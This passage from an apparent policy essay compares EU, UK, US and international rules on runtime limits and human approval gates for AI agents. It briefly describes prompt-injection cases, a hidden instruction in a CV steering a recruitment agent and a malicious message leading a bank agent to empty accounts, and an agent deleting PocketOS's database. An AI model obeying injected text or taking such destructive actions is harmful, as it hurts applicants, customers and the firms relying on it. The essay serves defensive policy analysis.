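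If an agent reads CVs and rejects or invites applicants, a hidden instruction in a CV is a foreseeable attack, so Articles 9 and 15 require the provider to deal with it. The provider could remove the agent's power to send rejections, or have a gate hold each decision until a recruiter confirms it. It might instead argue that training and testing have reduced the risk enough. The Act requires a result but leaves the method largely open, so a gate is an obvious way to comply but not the only one.

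The stop button is a firmer requirement but a weak runtime limit. It works only if somebody presses it in time, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. "Safe state" is also hard to define for office work. Stopping the recruitment agent after it has rejected half the applicants may leave the other half with an unfair advantage.

Providers must meet these requirements before they sell a high-risk system or put it into service, so the Act comes closest to a general legal precondition for agents. For most of the listed uses, however, providers assess their own compliance, as Knight Capital did. Products that already need outside approval get a more independent check.

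The duties are also not yet in force. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company can therefore deploy a recruitment agent today without meeting Articles 9, 14 and 15, though other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply.

### Voluntary commitments and drafts in the United States

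US proposals mostly concern the companies that develop models. The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by leading AI companies on matters such as internal safety teams and outside audits. It doesn't specify which actions a business's agents may take.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Such a rule might help someone like the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list to somebody else's assistant. Liability would give developers good reason to build limits into their products or require them in customer contracts, but less reason to prevent harm to the user who chose the agent's permissions. The draft may still change or fail to pass.

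The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has an AI Agent Standards Initiative to make agents secure and able to work together. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, though a contract or law can make them compulsory. The six cyber agencies refer readers to NIST's existing frameworks on AI risk and on "zero trust" networks, which check every request, even those from inside the network. Those frameworks suit a gate well, but NIST wrote them before most companies had agents to control, and the six agencies describe the relevant standards as immature.

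### Whether permission depends on a runtime limit

The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Binding? | Limits | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cyber agencies, May 2026 | No | Least privilege, hard constraints, approval of high-impact actions | Before implementation, at deployment and in use |
| IMDA, version 1.5, May 2026 | No | Limits on tools and access, approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions | From the planning stage |
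| FSB, October 2026 | No | Risk-based triggers for approval | Before deployment and in use |
| FCA, November 2026 | Explains binding rules | Controls that work in real time, with the method left open | Authorisation before any regulated activity |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk controls, human override, a stop function | Before sale or first use |

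In some older fields, permission to operate depends on runtime limits. An EU investment firm has to set order limits before it deploys a trading algorithm, and a car maker can't get approval for a self-steering car without a fallback. These rules apply even if the algorithm or the car uses a language model. But none of the texts in the table makes a gate an explicit legal condition for using an ordinary office agent.

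The cyber agencies' guidance comes closest to supporting the claim that limits are becoming a precondition, because it calls two sets of measures "prerequisites". Its conclusion calls governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites" but doesn't include hard constraints. An appendix of prerequisites for implementing agents does include least privilege and expiring credentials, which limit what an agent can reach. But the guidance isn't enforceable, and its disclaimer states that the contents are general and not legal advice.

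General duties may do more than voluntary guidance to make limits hard to avoid. Suppose a UK bank lets an agent move customers' money without a cap, and the agent empties several accounts after reading a malicious message. Under the Consumer Duty, the bank would have to explain why it didn't foresee the harm, which would be difficult after six security agencies had publicly warned about prompt injection and excessive access. Voluntary guidance can therefore affect how people judge whether a firm has met a binding duty.

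This pressure is weaker than a precondition because it usually takes effect after something has gone wrong. It also depends on who is harmed. A company that loses only its own files to an agent's mistake may not have breached a duty to anyone, and regulators are unlikely to ask about its gate.

### Cost for small firms

Industry groups accept much of this advice but don't want it to become compulsory. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, told the FSB in response to its draft that sound practices and case studies should not become prescriptive requirements. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI can create risks (GFMA, 2026).

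Cost is a stronger objection for small firms, because much of a gate's cost doesn't depend on how often the agent acts. In the earlier example, a gate saved $41,000 a month on 10,000 actions. A small firm whose agent takes 500 similar actions a month would save about $2,050 a month, or $24,600 a year. If the gate costs $50,000 a year to build and maintain, the firm would lose money on it.

DIGIT reports that the FSB lets firms adapt the practices to their size, complexity and exposure to risk, with more extensive safeguards for large institutions and critical functions. This is reasonable as long as size doesn't outweigh exposure. PocketOS was much smaller than a bank, but its agent could delete everything the company's customers relied on.

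A small firm can also get much of the benefit without building a gate. Not giving the agent a tool costs nothing, many banks already offer payment limits, and it is cheap to keep backups where the agent's credentials don't work. The cyber agencies' full list, which includes cryptographic identities for every agent and several independent monitoring systems, is realistic mainly for large organisations.

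### Rules that age quickly

A detailed rule about today's agents may make little sense in two years. UK Finance (2025), the trade association for British banks, argued in November 2025 that regulators should not introduce extra rules or guidance on agents prematurely, and should first consult the industry to understand the technology.

The FCA largely agrees. It doesn't plan extra regulations for AI and prefers to give firms flexibility under its existing frameworks. IMDA calls its framework a living document and revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. The FSB has also promised to update its practices. Its "synthetic employees" guideline lasted only four months, which is a good reason not to put such ideas into law too soon.

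Some limits stay useful much longer than others. Saltzer and Schroeder described least privilege in 1975, and it would have protected PocketOS in 2026. A cap on daily payments works the same way whichever model proposes the payment. Advice about how to arrange a prompt or filter out injected instructions depends much more on how current models work. The cyber agencies recommend both kinds of measures. Regulators could reasonably make the durable limits compulsory for the most dangerous actions and leave the rest as guidance.

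Flexibility also makes it harder for firms to judge whether they comply. A broker under RTS 6 knows that it needs a limit on order value, but a bank that follows the FCA's general expectations can't be sure in advance that its controls are good enough. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice should help. The FCA also offers firms help with testing through its AI Lab and plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and technology providers.

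### Little measured evidence

The advice contains few measurements of how well its recommendations work. The cyber agencies illustrate the risks with invented scenarios. They warn that current evaluations only partly capture real conditions and that small changes in wording can alter the results. In their view, these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

The agencies advise caution until the methods improve. They say organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Uncertainty about agents is a good reason to limit irreversible actions, but a much weaker reason to adopt any particular control. For example, the agencies recommend giving agents trust scores and having agents check one another's outputs, but this uncertainty is not evidence that either measure works.

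The experiments on gates give stronger support for fixed rules than the advice itself does. The evidence for human approval is much less encouraging, yet the cyber agencies, IMDA and the FSB all rely on human approval for the most serious actions. IMDA's recommendation to audit approvers is the best response to this problem so far. A regulator could also ask firms to plant harmless test requests among the real ones and report how many their approvers refuse.
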